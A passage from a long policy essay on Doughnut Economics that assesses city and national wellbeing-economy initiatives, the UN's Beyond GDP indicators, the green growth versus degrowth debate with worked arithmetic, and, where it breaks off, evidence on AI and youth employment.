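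A better study would cover many cities and compare early adopters of the Doughnut with places that adopted it several years later. The later adopters are presumably similar in outlook, so their record before they adopted it would show roughly what a sympathetic city does without the model. The study should also measure outcomes that a council can affect. CE Delft has made a start for Amsterdam by separating the emissions that the city can reduce directly from those it can only help others reduce.

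"Adopting the Doughnut" can mean several different things. DEAL's guide for local governments, *Cities and Regions Let's Get Started*, offers nine "pathways" as a library of options rather than a set of steps. A study that averaged results across decision wheels, city plans and one-off workshops could easily miss one tool that works among several that don't, so it would be more useful to test one tool at a time.

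DEAL could do this by choosing at random which local governments get help with a particular tool first, if it can't help them all at once. Those still waiting would be a fair comparison group. DEAL met more than 100 local governments in four years, and a trial with perhaps 50 on each side could probably detect a large change in how councils spend money, but not a small change in emissions.

Cornwall could learn much sooner, and almost for free, whether its digital wheel changes proposals. The wheel lets officers return to their answers while they design a project. If the council kept each version, researchers could count how often a proposal changed between the first wheel and the final vote, and ask officers why. The council could also require the full wheel for a random half of its smaller decisions, while keeping the equality questions in all of them to meet its legal duties. If proposals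 in both halves changed equally often, the wheel would be mostly paperwork. The University of Exeter's *Towards a Sustainable Economy* project has already used the Doughnut to assess Cornwall's social and environmental conditions, which gives later researchers a baseline for measuring effects on the county itself.

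## How far have national governments gone?

No national government seems to have formally adopted the Doughnut. DEAL would have every reason to announce it if one had, but *Government & Policy*, its web page about its work with national and international bodies, lists only weaker examples. Michael D. Higgins endorsed the Doughnut as president of Ireland, a largely ceremonial post. The European Commission has experimented with it and hosted a webinar, and campaigners gave vegan doughnuts to EU decision-makers. The Women's Equality Party, a small British party that never won a seat in Parliament, made the Doughnut official policy.

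France probably came closest to using the Doughnut to guide national policy. According to DEAL's *Environmental assessment in France* (2020), the French government took a Doughnut approach to assessing the country's environment. But an assessment describes a country's condition without committing ministers to staying within a limit.

Academic researchers have reached similar conclusions. Diaconaşu, Frăticiu and colleagues (2026), in *On ‘Doghnut Economics’*, find that very few countries or cities apply the model's principles, and they urge caution about its reliance on a "benevolent state". Angresius, Büchs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards post-growth policymaking*, interviewed people involved in government initiatives in Europe, New Zealand and Canada. Their Doughnut cases are all local or regional, and every national government in their sample was pursuing a "wellbeing economy" instead.

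Academics define a wellbeing economy as one that serves human wellbeing within ecological limits, which is nearly the same idea as the Doughnut. But governments that use the term have mostly chosen a set of indicators to put beside GDP. Iceland has 39. Such a list can be very useful, but it usually lacks the Doughnut's ceiling, so a country can improve on most of its indicators while its footprint grows. One expert told Angresius and colleagues that many of these frameworks are just selections of indicators and don't treat the economy as part of society and nature.

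### The Wellbeing Economy Governments

The main group for such countries is the Wellbeing Economy Governments partnership (WEGo), which Scotland, Iceland and New Zealand founded in 2018. Wales and Finland joined later, and Canada takes part. Two of the founding leaders, Katrín Jakobsdóttir of Iceland and Nicola Sturgeon of Scotland, describe its origins in their Time opinion piece, *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026). The table combines their account with the updates that members gave each other in November 2024, which appear in the group's second annual report, the Scottish Government's *Wellbeing economy governments partnership*.

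| Government | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Scotland | A monitor of how well the economy serves people, national outcomes set in law, a payment for poorer families with children, and a 2026 law to keep more wealth in local communities |
| Iceland | 39 wellbeing indicators, longer parental leave, and a proposal to build wellbeing into the budget |
| Finland | An "Economy of Wellbeing" action plan for 2023–2025 |
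| Canada | Work to include "Quality of Life" outcomes in reviews of the budget and spending |
| Wales | A legal duty on public bodies to consider future generations |
| New Zealand | A "social investment" approach with a new central agency |

Some of these policies clearly help people, but it's harder to credit them to the wellbeing economy, because left-leaning governments in rich countries often adopt such policies anyway. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon present Iceland's parental leave as an example of the approach. Each parent now gets six months and can transfer six weeks of it to the other. But Iceland has reserved part of the leave for fathers since the early 2000s. They also mention Scotland's Baby Box, a package of essentials for every newborn, which began in 2017, a year before the partnership existed.

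The partnership is still active but small in scale. The Scottish Government's chief economist chairs it, and WEAll, the campaign network that helped create it, says Scotland also provides the secretariat. Members exchange advice and have no power over each other. The annual report for November 2024 to October 2025 lists meetings in Rome, Brussels and Cardiff, policy seminars, and a prize from the president of Iceland, but it contains much less information on whether people's lives improved.

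The partnership is not opposed to growth either, though none of its members has adopted Raworth's agnosticism about it. The Scottish Government reports that members meeting in Brussels in June 2025 agreed that the direction and quality of growth matter more than its pace. Scotland named "sustainable economic growth" as one of its four national priorities. New Zealand argued for "good growth" and rejected degrowth.

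### Wales's legal duty

Wales has gone furthest in law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 sets seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language. The Act applies to 55 public bodies, 12 local partnerships called Public Services Boards, and many town and community councils, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

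Each public body must set its own wellbeing objectives and work towards all seven goals, including those outside its normal remit. A health board, for instance, must also support wildlife and the Welsh language. The Act also prescribes five "ways of working": thinking long term, preventing problems, joining up objectives, collaborating with other bodies and involving the public.

The goal of a "prosperous Wales" is close to the Doughnut, because the Act defines it partly as a low-carbon society that recognises the limits of the global environment. But the Act doesn't put numbers on those limits, and public bodies write their own objectives, so a council can fulfil its duty under the Act without staying within any particular limit.

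Enforcement is weak. The Act created an independent Future Generations Commissioner, currently Derek Walker, who monitors public bodies, advises them and encourages good practice. Under section 20 he can also review a body's conduct and make recommendations, which the body must take reasonable steps to follow unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to deal with the problem. He can't fine anyone or overturn a decision. The courts haven't made up for his limited powers. When opponents of a school closure relied on the Act, a High Court judge refused to let the case proceed because the duty was too general and aspirational to enforce in that way.

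The commissioner therefore relies heavily on persuasion. In Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, he asks for a pause that he has no power to order.

Persuasion may sometimes have been enough. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan to build a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, and the Welsh Government dropped the plan in 2019. But the road would have cost more than £1 billion, so the government also had a financial reason to cancel it. The debate about the motorway has since resumed, and in October 2026 Walker issued a statement ahead of a new announcement about it, Future Generations Wales' *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*.

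Reviews of the Act are mixed. The Auditor General for Wales must examine how public bodies apply it. His first round of examinations, published in 2020, found that the bodies supported the Act and could give examples of using it, but needed to improve on all five ways of working. Walker writes in his 2026 annual report that the past year showed that the legislation works. Three months later, in Future Generations Wales' *New inequality stats show ‘structural failure of action’ says Future Generations Commissioner*, he was much less positive about the country's progress. He may be right both times, because the Act influences how public bodies plan, while inequality depends a great deal on wages, taxes and benefits, and the British government controls most taxes and benefits. Walker's legal role is to promote the duty as well as monitor it, so he is not a neutral judge.

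The Act's main achievement may be that it has lasted. It has a permanent office and a budget, and a Welsh leader who lost interest in it could not end it without persuading the Welsh parliament to repeal it. But Labour passed the Act and then led the Welsh Government for the next ten years, so the Act has had supportive governments for most of its existence.

### New Zealand after the wellbeing budgets

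New Zealand put wellbeing into its budget instead. In 2019 Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government presented its first "wellbeing budget", with five priorities: mental health, child wellbeing, opportunities for Māori and Pacific people, productivity, and a low-emissions economy. Ministers who wanted new money had to explain how their proposals would serve these priorities, using wellbeing measures from the Treasury. The clearest result was a NZ$1.9 billion package for mental health. In 2020 Parliament also changed the law on public finance so that governments had to state the wellbeing objectives behind their budgets.

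The reform was narrower than its name suggests. It mainly affected new spending, which is a small part of any budget, and most of the money still went where it had gone the year before. It set no ecological ceiling. The 2020 law also let each government choose its own objectives, so Ardern's successors could drop her priorities.

In New Zealand, a coalition led by the centre-right National Party took office in November 2023 and stopped presenting wellbeing budgets. According to the Scottish Government, the New Zealand government told its partners a year later that existing wellbeing work was continuing, with a renewed focus on indigenous people and future generations. The main development it reported was more money for social investment, which means spending early on people likely to need expensive help later and measuring the results.

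Social investment has something in common with Wales's emphasis on prevention, but an earlier National government developed it in the 2010s, before Ardern took office. Mostly analysis survived from the Ardern years, along with New Zealand's membership of WEGo, but not the idea that wellbeing is the purpose of the whole budget.

### Bhutan puts growth first

Bhutan is a harder test because its commitment is much older and its kings supported it. Since the 1970s it has aimed for Gross National Happiness, which is in its constitution and now covers nine areas of life, including health, education, living standards and ecological diversity. But in *Gambling to develop*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Yusuf (2026) writes that "GDP growth is now the primary objective".

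The reason is that young people are leaving. Youth unemployment reached 17.7 per cent in 2024, and by 2025 about 66,000 Bhutanese lived abroad, while 797,000 people lived at home. Many of those who left were graduates or worked in health, education and hospitality. Bhutan's GDP is about $4,000 per person, so almost any rich country can offer them better pay.

Bhutan's government wants the country to become a high-income country by 2034 and to increase its GDP tenfold between 2024 and 2050. The GDP target requires average growth of about 9.3 per cent a year. Growth averaged 3.5 per cent over the past decade, a rate that would multiply GDP by only about 2.4 in 26 years. To grow faster, Bhutan is building more hydropower, trying to attract wealthy tourists, mining cryptocurrency with its cheap electricity, and planning a new city called Gelephu Mindfulness City on an area about three times the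 size of Singapore.

DEAL's *Strategic partnership for people and the planet* describes the same city very differently, as an example of a project based on Gross National Happiness, with businesses chosen because their approach fits. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can put growth first and still turn away investors who don't share its values. Bhutan also remains one of the few countries whose forests absorb more carbon dioxide than the country emits, and hydropower needn't change that.

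An advocate of the Doughnut can fairly say that Bhutan's pursuit of growth is consistent with the model, because the growth is meant to end a shortfall. A tenth of Bhutan's people live on less than $8.30 a day, and Raworth's doubts about growth concern rich countries far more than poor ones.

But it isn't clear that growth will do that. Yusuf notes that Bhutan's growth in the past five years was "relatively jobless", so youth unemployment rose while the economy expanded. Dams and cryptocurrency farms employ few people once they're built. Tourism employs 30,000 people directly, but hotels are already recruiting abroad because they can't fill their vacancies. Bhutan seems to lack jobs that its young people want at wages that compete with those abroad, and a larger GDP would help only if it came with such jobs. Cryptocurrency has already helped a little, because the government used the revenue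 to raise civil servants' pay.

Other countries can learn more from Bhutan about how governments respond to pressure than about happiness. Bhutan had been officially committed to happiness for half a century and had put the goal in its constitution, but it still changed its priorities once enough people could leave. DEAL's *Embedding Indigenous wisdom in constitutions* says that Bolivia, China and Ecuador have also written such goals into their constitutions, but concedes that results vary. Ecuador, for example, has continued to rely on oil exports.

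### What officials say gets in the way

Angresius and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on why these efforts struggle. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they held 18 interviews of 40 to 80 minutes each about 14 wellbeing economy and Doughnut initiatives in 11 countries. The interviewees included an official from each of the six WEGo governments. They sorted obstacles and sources of help into three levels, which political scientists call polity, politics and policy.

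| Level | Barriers | Enablers |
|---|---|---|
| Polity: institutions and economic structures | An economy that depends on growth; separate departments with little money or staff for the work | Crises that expose failing institutions; long-term priorities set in law |
| Politics: how people compete and negotiate | Pro-growth arguments; resistance to change; powerful opponents; the loss of a supportive government | A sense of urgency; committed individuals and leaders; alliances; public participation; a broad idea that most people can accept |
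| Policy: the resulting tools and measures | New tools that have little influence on decisions; too many competing frameworks | None found |

Committed individuals and senior politicians mattered more than pressure from civil society. One national official said that wherever the idea had taken hold, there was usually a president, prime minister, finance ministry or king behind it. This dependence on individuals makes the work fragile. Changes of government weakened several initiatives and ended others, and some were about to close for lack of funding. All three of WEGo's founding leaders have since left office.

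The interviewees also found that colleagues stopped listening if they criticised growth openly, but could attach the new label to the old policy if they kept quiet. In one city the environment department produced a Doughnut portrait while the council wrote an economic strategy that had little to do with it. Another interviewee complained that a government had confined the wellbeing economy to its own silo, although it was meant to connect departments.

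These accounts are believable, but they come mostly from people who work on the initiatives or campaign for them. They may overestimate how much depends on committed individuals like themselves, and they are likely to see a finance ministry's scepticism as a barrier rather than a reasonable objection. Angresius and colleagues didn't interview the opponents. They had little more than one interview per initiative, so they couldn't examine any country in depth, as they acknowledge. They also didn't compare the Doughnut with the wellbeing economy. They write from a post-growth perspective, and "the economic growth paradigm" is both their starting point and their main explanation.

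The most practical advice came from two interviewees, who recommended legislation. One of them, a regional official, said that a legal framework was "dictating everything we do". Wales and New Zealand fit that advice fairly well. Wales's legal duty has outlasted the leaders who introduced it, while New Zealand's wellbeing budgets ended soon after the leaders who introduced them left. Bhutan is a warning that even a goal protected by a constitution may remain official but lose its place as the top priority.

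### The United Nations looks beyond GDP

Governments may find it easier to change their goals if other countries do too, and the United Nations is trying to agree on common measures to complement GDP. UN members asked for them in the Pact for the Future in 2024. The Secretary-General then appointed 14 experts, led by the economists Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu, to a High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The group's *Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026, recommends 31 indicators. They include healthy life expectancy, loneliness and the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth, and nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals.

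The experts thank Raworth and her co-author Andrew Fanning for their contributions and name respect for planetary boundaries as a founding principle. They also argue for strong sustainability when they warn of a "sustainability mirage", in which a country's growing stock of machinery and skills hides the destruction of nature.

The indicators themselves are weaker on this point. Only two represent respect for the planet: greenhouse gas emissions and an index of how intact a country's wildlife is. Neither has a limit. The list has no measure of fertiliser use, ocean acidification or synthetic chemicals, which are all part of the Doughnut. The experts also found no comprehensive measure of the harm countries cause abroad, and recommend developing one.

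They couldn't agree on a single headline number to compete with GDP. One option they discuss starts with household income, adjusts it for inequality, and lowers the result if health or the environment is poor. It would be easy to communicate, but it would allow the trade-offs that the Doughnut forbids. Suppose polluted air reduces a country's score by 10 per cent. With an income of $20,000 per person, the country scores $18,000. If its income rises to $23,000 and the air stays dirty, it scores $20,700, more than the $20,000 it would have scored with clean air and the old income.

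The experts use artificial intelligence as an example of what GDP can miss. AI could speed up productivity growth and cause mass unemployment at the same time, so they call it "myopic" to judge the technology by its contribution to GDP alone. Their dashboard would help because it includes unemployment, wealth inequality and life satisfaction, but it might not help quickly enough. Many countries publish GDP every quarter, while several of the proposed indicators currently arrive two to four years late.

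Governments have not yet adopted any of this. A September 2026 summary of more than 160 submissions showed opinion split over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to negotiations on a non-binding General Assembly resolution. Some countries have started anyway. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own.

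Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon welcome the UN's work but doubt that new statistics will be enough, because credit agencies rate a country's debt, and finance ministries judge its budget, on the assumption that GDP will grow. The new measures might influence governments more if they informed decisions about development finance, which the UN's summary says could eventually happen. National income per person largely determines which countries qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans. A poor country that could get better terms by reporting on hunger, pollution and inequality would have a strong reason to collect the data, and perhaps to overstate those problems.

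## Does living within the Doughnut mean an end to economic growth?

GDP is not one of the Doughnut's twenty-one dimensions, so in principle a country could live within the Doughnut whether its economy was growing, steady or shrinking. People disagree about whether a rich country can cut its damage to the planet fast enough while producing more every year, and about what would happen to jobs and pensions if it stopped growing.

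### Three positions

Raworth is agnostic about growth in her book, and she explains why in her 2017 essay *Are We There Yet?*. Getting into the Doughnut would shrink some industries, such as oil, mining and speculative finance, and expand others, such as renewable energy, public transport and building renovation. Nobody can predict whether the economy as a whole would grow or shrink. She compares a modern economy to a plane that can fly but has no landing gear, and wants rich countries to make sure their economies could land safely if growth ended.

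Advocates of degrowth are more definite about what would happen. In Resilience's *Degrowth* (2020), the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that the world uses about 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, roughly twice the sustainable level, and that rich countries cause the excess. He says these countries should therefore use much less energy and material, which would probably make GDP grow more slowly or fall, though that isn't the aim. He would expand trains, renewable energy and public services, and shrink industries such as advertising, private jets and industrial beef.

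Supporters of green growth think most of the damage comes from particular technologies, such as coal power stations, not GDP itself. They argue that governments can tax or ban these technologies, and that a growing economy makes it easier to pay for replacements. In Prospect's *Is green growth the future?*, a debate with Raworth, the economist Sam Fankhauser calls for well-regulated growth that respects planetary boundaries. He adds that a world 4 or 5 °C warmer would not have economic growth.

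All three sides want to replace fossil fuels quickly, and none wants poor countries to stay poor. They disagree mainly about what rich countries should do if clean technology spreads too slowly.

Raworth has since moved closer to post-growth economics. A 2023 Oxford Political Review interview with her is titled *Green growth is incredibly dangerous and deeply morally irresponsible*, which is much less agnostic than her book. She then co-wrote *Post-growth*, a review of the field, with Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025). *Post-growth* counts both Doughnut economics and degrowth as branches of post-growth research, and argues that growth makes it harder to reach net-zero emissions. In 2017 Raworth declined to predict what would happen to GDP. She still doesn't make a smaller GDP a goal, but she now treats the pursuit of growth in rich countries as an obstacle.

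### The arithmetic of green growth

A country's emissions depend on how much it produces and how much it emits for each unit of production:

emissions = GDP × emissions per unit of GDP

Emissions per unit of GDP are called emissions intensity. If emissions have to fall by 7 per cent a year, next year's emissions must be 0.93 times this year's. If GDP grows by 2 per cent, it will be 1.02 times as large. Intensity must therefore fall by:

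1 − 0.93 / 1.02 = 8.8% a year

The 7 per cent figure is realistic for an ambitious target. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's latest assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5 °C of warming by a substantial margin. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. This would require emissions to be 45 per cent below 2025 levels in 2035 and 69 per cent below them in 2040, or average annual cuts from 2025 of 5.8 and 7.5 per cent respectively.

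A less ambitious scenario, which keeps warming below 2 °C, allows about 10 billion tonnes more in 2035. That implies a cut of about 28 per cent from 2025, or 3.2 per cent a year.

The table compares these needs with the rates achieved so far. The achieved rates come from a study led by the statistician Adrian Raftery, described in the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025). They cover only carbon dioxide, while the UN's scenarios cover all greenhouse gases, so the comparison is approximate.

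| | Fall in emissions intensity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| **Achieved** | |
| World, before the 2015 Paris Agreement | 1.1 |
| World, since the Paris Agreement | 3.1 |
| China, over roughly the past decade | about 4.5 |
| **Needed** | |
| Below 2 °C, with 2% GDP growth | 5.1 |
| Emissions fall 7% a year, with no GDP growth | 7.0 |
| Emissions fall 7% a year, with 2% GDP growth | 8.8 |
| Emissions fall 7% a year, with 3% GDP growth | 9.7 |

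To meet the ambitious target, intensity would have to fall at a rate of 8.8 per cent, almost three times as fast as it has since 2015. Ending growth would lower the required rate only to 7 per cent, still more than twice what the world has managed. Supporters of green growth can fairly say that most of the progress towards the target has to come from cleaner technology, with or without growth.

Small annual differences add up, though. If intensity keeps falling by 3.1 per cent a year, emissions would be 11 per cent lower after ten years of 2 per cent growth. With no growth they would be 27 per cent lower, almost enough for the 2 °C scenario. This is a good argument for the post-growth side, but it overstates what their policies would achieve. The calculation assumes that technology would improve just as fast in a stagnant economy, even though firms would replace old equipment less often.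 It also assumes that growth stops everywhere, including in poor countries, which nobody in this debate wants.

### Carbon dioxide is decoupling from GDP

Decoupling is relative if emissions rise more slowly than GDP, and absolute if they fall while GDP rises. Absolute decoupling used to be rare but is now fairly common. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a report by the British think tank ECIU, examined 113 countries and found that 43 of them cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. Those 43 countries produce 46 per cent of the world's GDP.

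That method counts any fall, however small. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, counts only significant cuts. It finds fewer countries, but its count is rising faster. In its 2025 carbon budget, 35 countries had significantly cut fossil emissions over ten years while their economies grew, up from 18 in the previous decade.

Moving factories abroad doesn't explain all of this. The World Economic Forum's *How ‘crocodile economics’ is proving growth and climate action can thrive together* (2025) shows a similar pattern in 27 countries and the European Union after counting emissions from imported goods. The title refers to a chart in which the lines for rising GDP and falling emissions open like a crocodile's jaws.

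The cuts are still too slow. The same article cites an estimate that, at recent rates, countries that had decoupled would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent. That is about 1.4 per cent a year. Kallis and colleagues cite research suggesting that Britain would need to cut its emissions by 10 per cent a year and Sweden by 12 per cent, double what their governments have promised. Like all national carbon shares, those figures depend on the rule used to divide emissions among countries. Kallis and colleagues also point out that many rich countries decoupled between 2005 and 2015, when their growth was unusually slow, and that the 2008 recession caused much of the fall in American emissions.

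Both sides can cite the newest figures. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But the conflict with Iran has also reduced oil use, probably only temporarily, and the project's scientists don't think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a lasting decline.

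Past rates are a poor guide to what is possible because they have been changing quickly. The world's carbon intensity now falls almost three times as fast as it did before 2015, and solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. A country can replace coal almost completely with another source of electricity. Green growth is therefore plausible for carbon dioxide in the long run, but there is no good evidence yet that it can meet the tighter deadlines.

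### Materials and nature are harder

Material use can fall but never reach zero, because houses and railways have to be built from something. Kallis and colleagues report that GDP often grows faster than material use, but reviews of the evidence have found no sustained absolute decoupling, in which material use falls while GDP grows. Some rich countries extract less at home, but they import more, and their total material footprint keeps growing.

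Efficiency saves less energy than it seems to because of the rebound effect. When a car uses less fuel, driving gets cheaper, so people drive further or spend the savings on something else that takes energy. Kallis and colleagues cite estimates that rebounds cancelled 78 to 101 per cent of the energy savings in the United States, Britain and some other European countries. A shift from factories to services doesn't solve the problem either, because hospitals and offices need buildings and equipment, and their staff spend their wages on goods.

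To halve the world's material use in 25 years, it would have to fall by 2.7 per cent a year. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, materials per unit of GDP would have to fall by 4.6 per cent a year. That is lower than the rate for carbon, but the world has no record of absolute cuts in material use.

Tonnes are a crude measure of harm, however, because a tonne of gravel does much less damage than a tonne of coal or beef. A supporter of green growth could reasonably accept a larger material footprint if its most harmful parts were shrinking.

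The best global evidence on nature comes from land. In Fanning and Raworth's data, overshoot grew by between 10 and 25 per cent from 2000 to 2022 for both lost forest and the plant growth that people harvest or destroy. GDP grew far faster, so this counts as relative decoupling, but the damage to nature still increased.

Land use depends heavily on what people eat, so a country could spare a lot of forest by eating less beef, whatever happened to its GDP. A carbon tax on power stations won't spare that forest, so governments would need separate policies for farming and land. Without them, a country could cut its carbon emissions sharply while its effect on wildlife got worse.

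### How far would incomes in rich countries have to fall?

Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies global inequality, thinks most people who want to end growth haven't noticed how poor the world is. In *The Illusion of “Degrowth” in a Poor and Unequal World* (2025), a reprint of a 2017 essay, he tests the idea of ending growth by holding the world's total income at its present level. All his figures adjust for price differences between countries.

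If nobody's share changed, about 15 per cent of people would stay below $1.90 a day forever. No advocate of degrowth would accept that, so Milanovic tries sharing the income more equally:

1. Half the people in Western countries live on more than $14,600 a year after tax, and half on less. Raising everyone below that level to it would take about 2.7 times the world's total income.
2. The most that everyone can have without increasing the total is the world average, $5,500 a year.
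3. About 87 per cent of people in the West have more than that, so they would lose income. Someone on $14,600 would lose 62 per cent of it.
4. Among the 27 per cent of the world's people above the average, the mean loss would be almost two thirds. The richest tenth of the world would lose 80 per cent.

Milanovic imagines a 13-hour working week, with factories and schools open for a third of their usual time. He concludes that no electorate would choose this, and prefers better technology and taxes on the most polluting goods.

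Hickel begins his reply by offering $17,600 a person as a correction to Milanovic's world average, but the two figures measure different things. Hickel's is GDP, which includes investment and public services such as schools and hospitals, while Milanovic's is household income after tax. Still, the gap between them supports Hickel's main point, that people don't pay for everything they need out of their own income.

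A family with free health care, cheap public housing and good buses can live well on much less than a family that buys all of these privately. Hickel says Spain's health system costs less than a quarter as much as the American one, and that Spaniards live five years longer. He also argues that countries can succeed on all the main social indicators with as little as $10,000 of GDP per person. Kallis and colleagues put the figure at around $15,000 for the most basic goals under existing arrangements. Both figures are below the present world average.

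Hickel also rejects Milanovic's picture of schools open one day in three, since he would shrink harmful industries and protect useful ones. This is a good answer to Milanovic's most alarming images, but a weaker one on private income. Free services need doctors, teachers and builders, so somebody must pay higher taxes or buy less of something else. Most people in rich countries would still have a lot less to spend on holidays, clothes and cars, even if they remained healthy and well educated.

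Milanovic's experiment doesn't describe Raworth's position either, because she never proposed to freeze the world's income. His complaint in his *Book Review* of *Doughnut Economics* is different. He writes that raising everyone to the typical income in rich countries would triple world GDP, and that she avoids this fact. Raworth answered that countries with incomes below about $12,500 a person should grow. In *On growth and people*, Milanovic (2018) then asked how far they should grow and how large the world economy would become. That is a reasonable question for anyone who says the planet has limits, and the Doughnut diagram doesn't answer it.

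The Global Justice Project's *The Global Justice Report* sets out a plan in which average income reaches €5,000 a month in every country by 2100, up from €290 in sub-Saharan Africa and €4,590 in North America and Oceania today. Incomes would grow by 3 to 4 per cent a year in the poorest regions and by at most 0.5 per cent in the richest, and warming would reach 1.8 °C.

World income per person would rise about 3.5 times under this plan, so the plan is largely consistent with Milanovic's arithmetic. It relies both on nearly ending growth in rich countries and on completely replacing fossil fuels before the end of the century, which supporters of green growth also want.

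The same researchers modelled a much poorer world, with €1,250 a month for everyone and no special changes in diet or industry. It warmed by 1.9 °C, slightly more than the richer one. So in their model, what people consumed affected warming more than their income did. But the plan also needs a global tax that takes up to 20 per cent of billionaires' wealth every year, and no existing institution could collect it.

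### Why productivity without growth costs jobs

Even people who would happily give up growth have reason to fear its absence, because modern economies depend on it in several ways. The link with jobs follows from simple arithmetic:

GDP = number of workers × hours per worker × output per hour

Output per hour, or productivity, tends to rise as firms adopt better machines and methods. If it rises and GDP doesn't, the total number of hours worked must fall. Take an invented country with 10 million workers on a 35-hour week, where productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year for ten years, or 16 per cent in all:

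| After ten years | GDP | Workers with jobs | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP keeps pace with productivity | +16% | 10 million | 35 |
| No growth, same working week | unchanged | 8.6 million | 35 |
| No growth, shorter working week | unchanged | 10 million | 30.2 |

In the second case, 1.4 million people lose their jobs, although the country is no poorer. In the third, everyone keeps a job, and weekly pay can stay the same because workers produce 16 per cent more per hour and employers can afford to raise hourly pay by the same amount. If faster automation raised productivity growth to 5 per cent a year, the working week would have to shrink to about 21 hours within ten years.

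Employers may not offer this bargain. Stratford and O'Neill (2020), in *The UK's Path to a Doughnut-Shaped Recovery*, argue that profit-seeking firms would rather use higher productivity to cut prices and sell more. Until about 1980, working hours in Britain fell as productivity rose. The decline then stalled as unions lost power, and managers, shareholders and landowners took more of the gains. If firms cut hours without raising hourly pay, the workers in the example lose 14 per cent of their income.

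The example assumes that the economy doesn't expand, and expansion is usually why people who lose one job find another. Many economists would object that a country doesn't have a fixed amount of work to share out, but that objection has less force here. A stronger objection is that productivity might not keep rising. Firms might need more labour if they had to use less energy and material, and a country could also move workers into jobs such as nursing and child care, where productivity grows slowly. Both would protect employment, but would leave people less free time than a shorter week. Workers also can't always replace each other, so a hospital that cut its surgeons' hours by 14 per cent couldn't fill the gap with unemployed clerks.

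### Pensions, taxes and debt

In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensions. If the number of pensioners rises by a fifth and total wages stay the same, workers must pay a fifth more or each pension must fall by a sixth. If total wages also grow by a fifth, the government can pay every pension in full without raising the contribution rate. But growth only helps if pensions rise more slowly than wages, so a country that links pensions to wages has to find the extra money even when its economy grows.

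Public services are also harder to fund without growth. A government that takes 40 per cent of GDP in tax gets more money every year if GDP grows, without raising rates. If GDP is flat, any increase in spending on care for the elderly requires higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Care also tends to get more expensive, because care homes must compete for staff with industries where higher productivity has raised wages.

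Debts are fixed sums of money, and people take them on expecting their incomes to rise. Suppose a government owes 100 per cent of GDP at 3 per cent interest. If GDP in money terms also grows by 3 per cent a year, the government can borrow to pay the interest and its debt stays at 100 per cent of GDP. If GDP stops growing, the government must collect 3 per cent of GDP more in taxes than it spends on everything except interest to keep the debt from rising. Inflation of 2 per cent would reduce the required surplus to about 1 per cent of GDP.

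Slow growth is more dangerous for households and firms than for governments, which can raise taxes. Stratford and O'Neill recommend that firms raise more money by selling shares, because firms can cut dividends in a bad year but must still pay interest on loans. They also want to tax landlords and monopolies more heavily, since owners who keep collecting the same rents from a stagnant economy take a growing share of it.

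This does not prove that economies must grow. Kallis and colleagues cite models in which an economy with positive interest rates stays stable without growing, as long as lenders pay their profits to households, who can spend them. But they also cite a study of ten past economies with little or no growth, where interest-bearing loans caused trouble and rulers sometimes had to cancel debts.

Reducing dependence on growth makes sense even for people who believe in green growth. Growth per person has slowed in rich countries since the 1960s without anyone planning it, and a government that can keep people employed through a stagnant decade can also close a polluting industry. This is the strongest part of Raworth's case because it doesn't depend on how fast technology improves. But Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that the first country to try the reforms might lose investment and international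 influence, and that no country is pursuing a post-growth programme that others could learn from.

They also acknowledge that little is known about the politics of post-growth. They cite surveys in which most Europeans favour post-growth ideas, but people can agree with a survey question without giving anything up, and Milanovic notes that no rich country welcomed the recession after 2008. Research on the German parliament found that politicians' private doubts about growth made little difference to what they said and did in office, because growth lets them avoid conflict over who gets what.

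## What does it offer people whose work is automated?

In an economy that doesn't grow, rising productivity eliminates jobs unless people work shorter hours. AI could raise productivity much faster than earlier machines did, and in the extreme case employers would have little reason to hire anyone, whether or not GDP grows. A government that took the Doughnut's social foundation seriously would then need another way for people to get an income.

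### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but young people are finding it harder to get into the jobs that AI does best. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the American payroll company ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among older workers.

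That figure combines a loss and a gain. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help.

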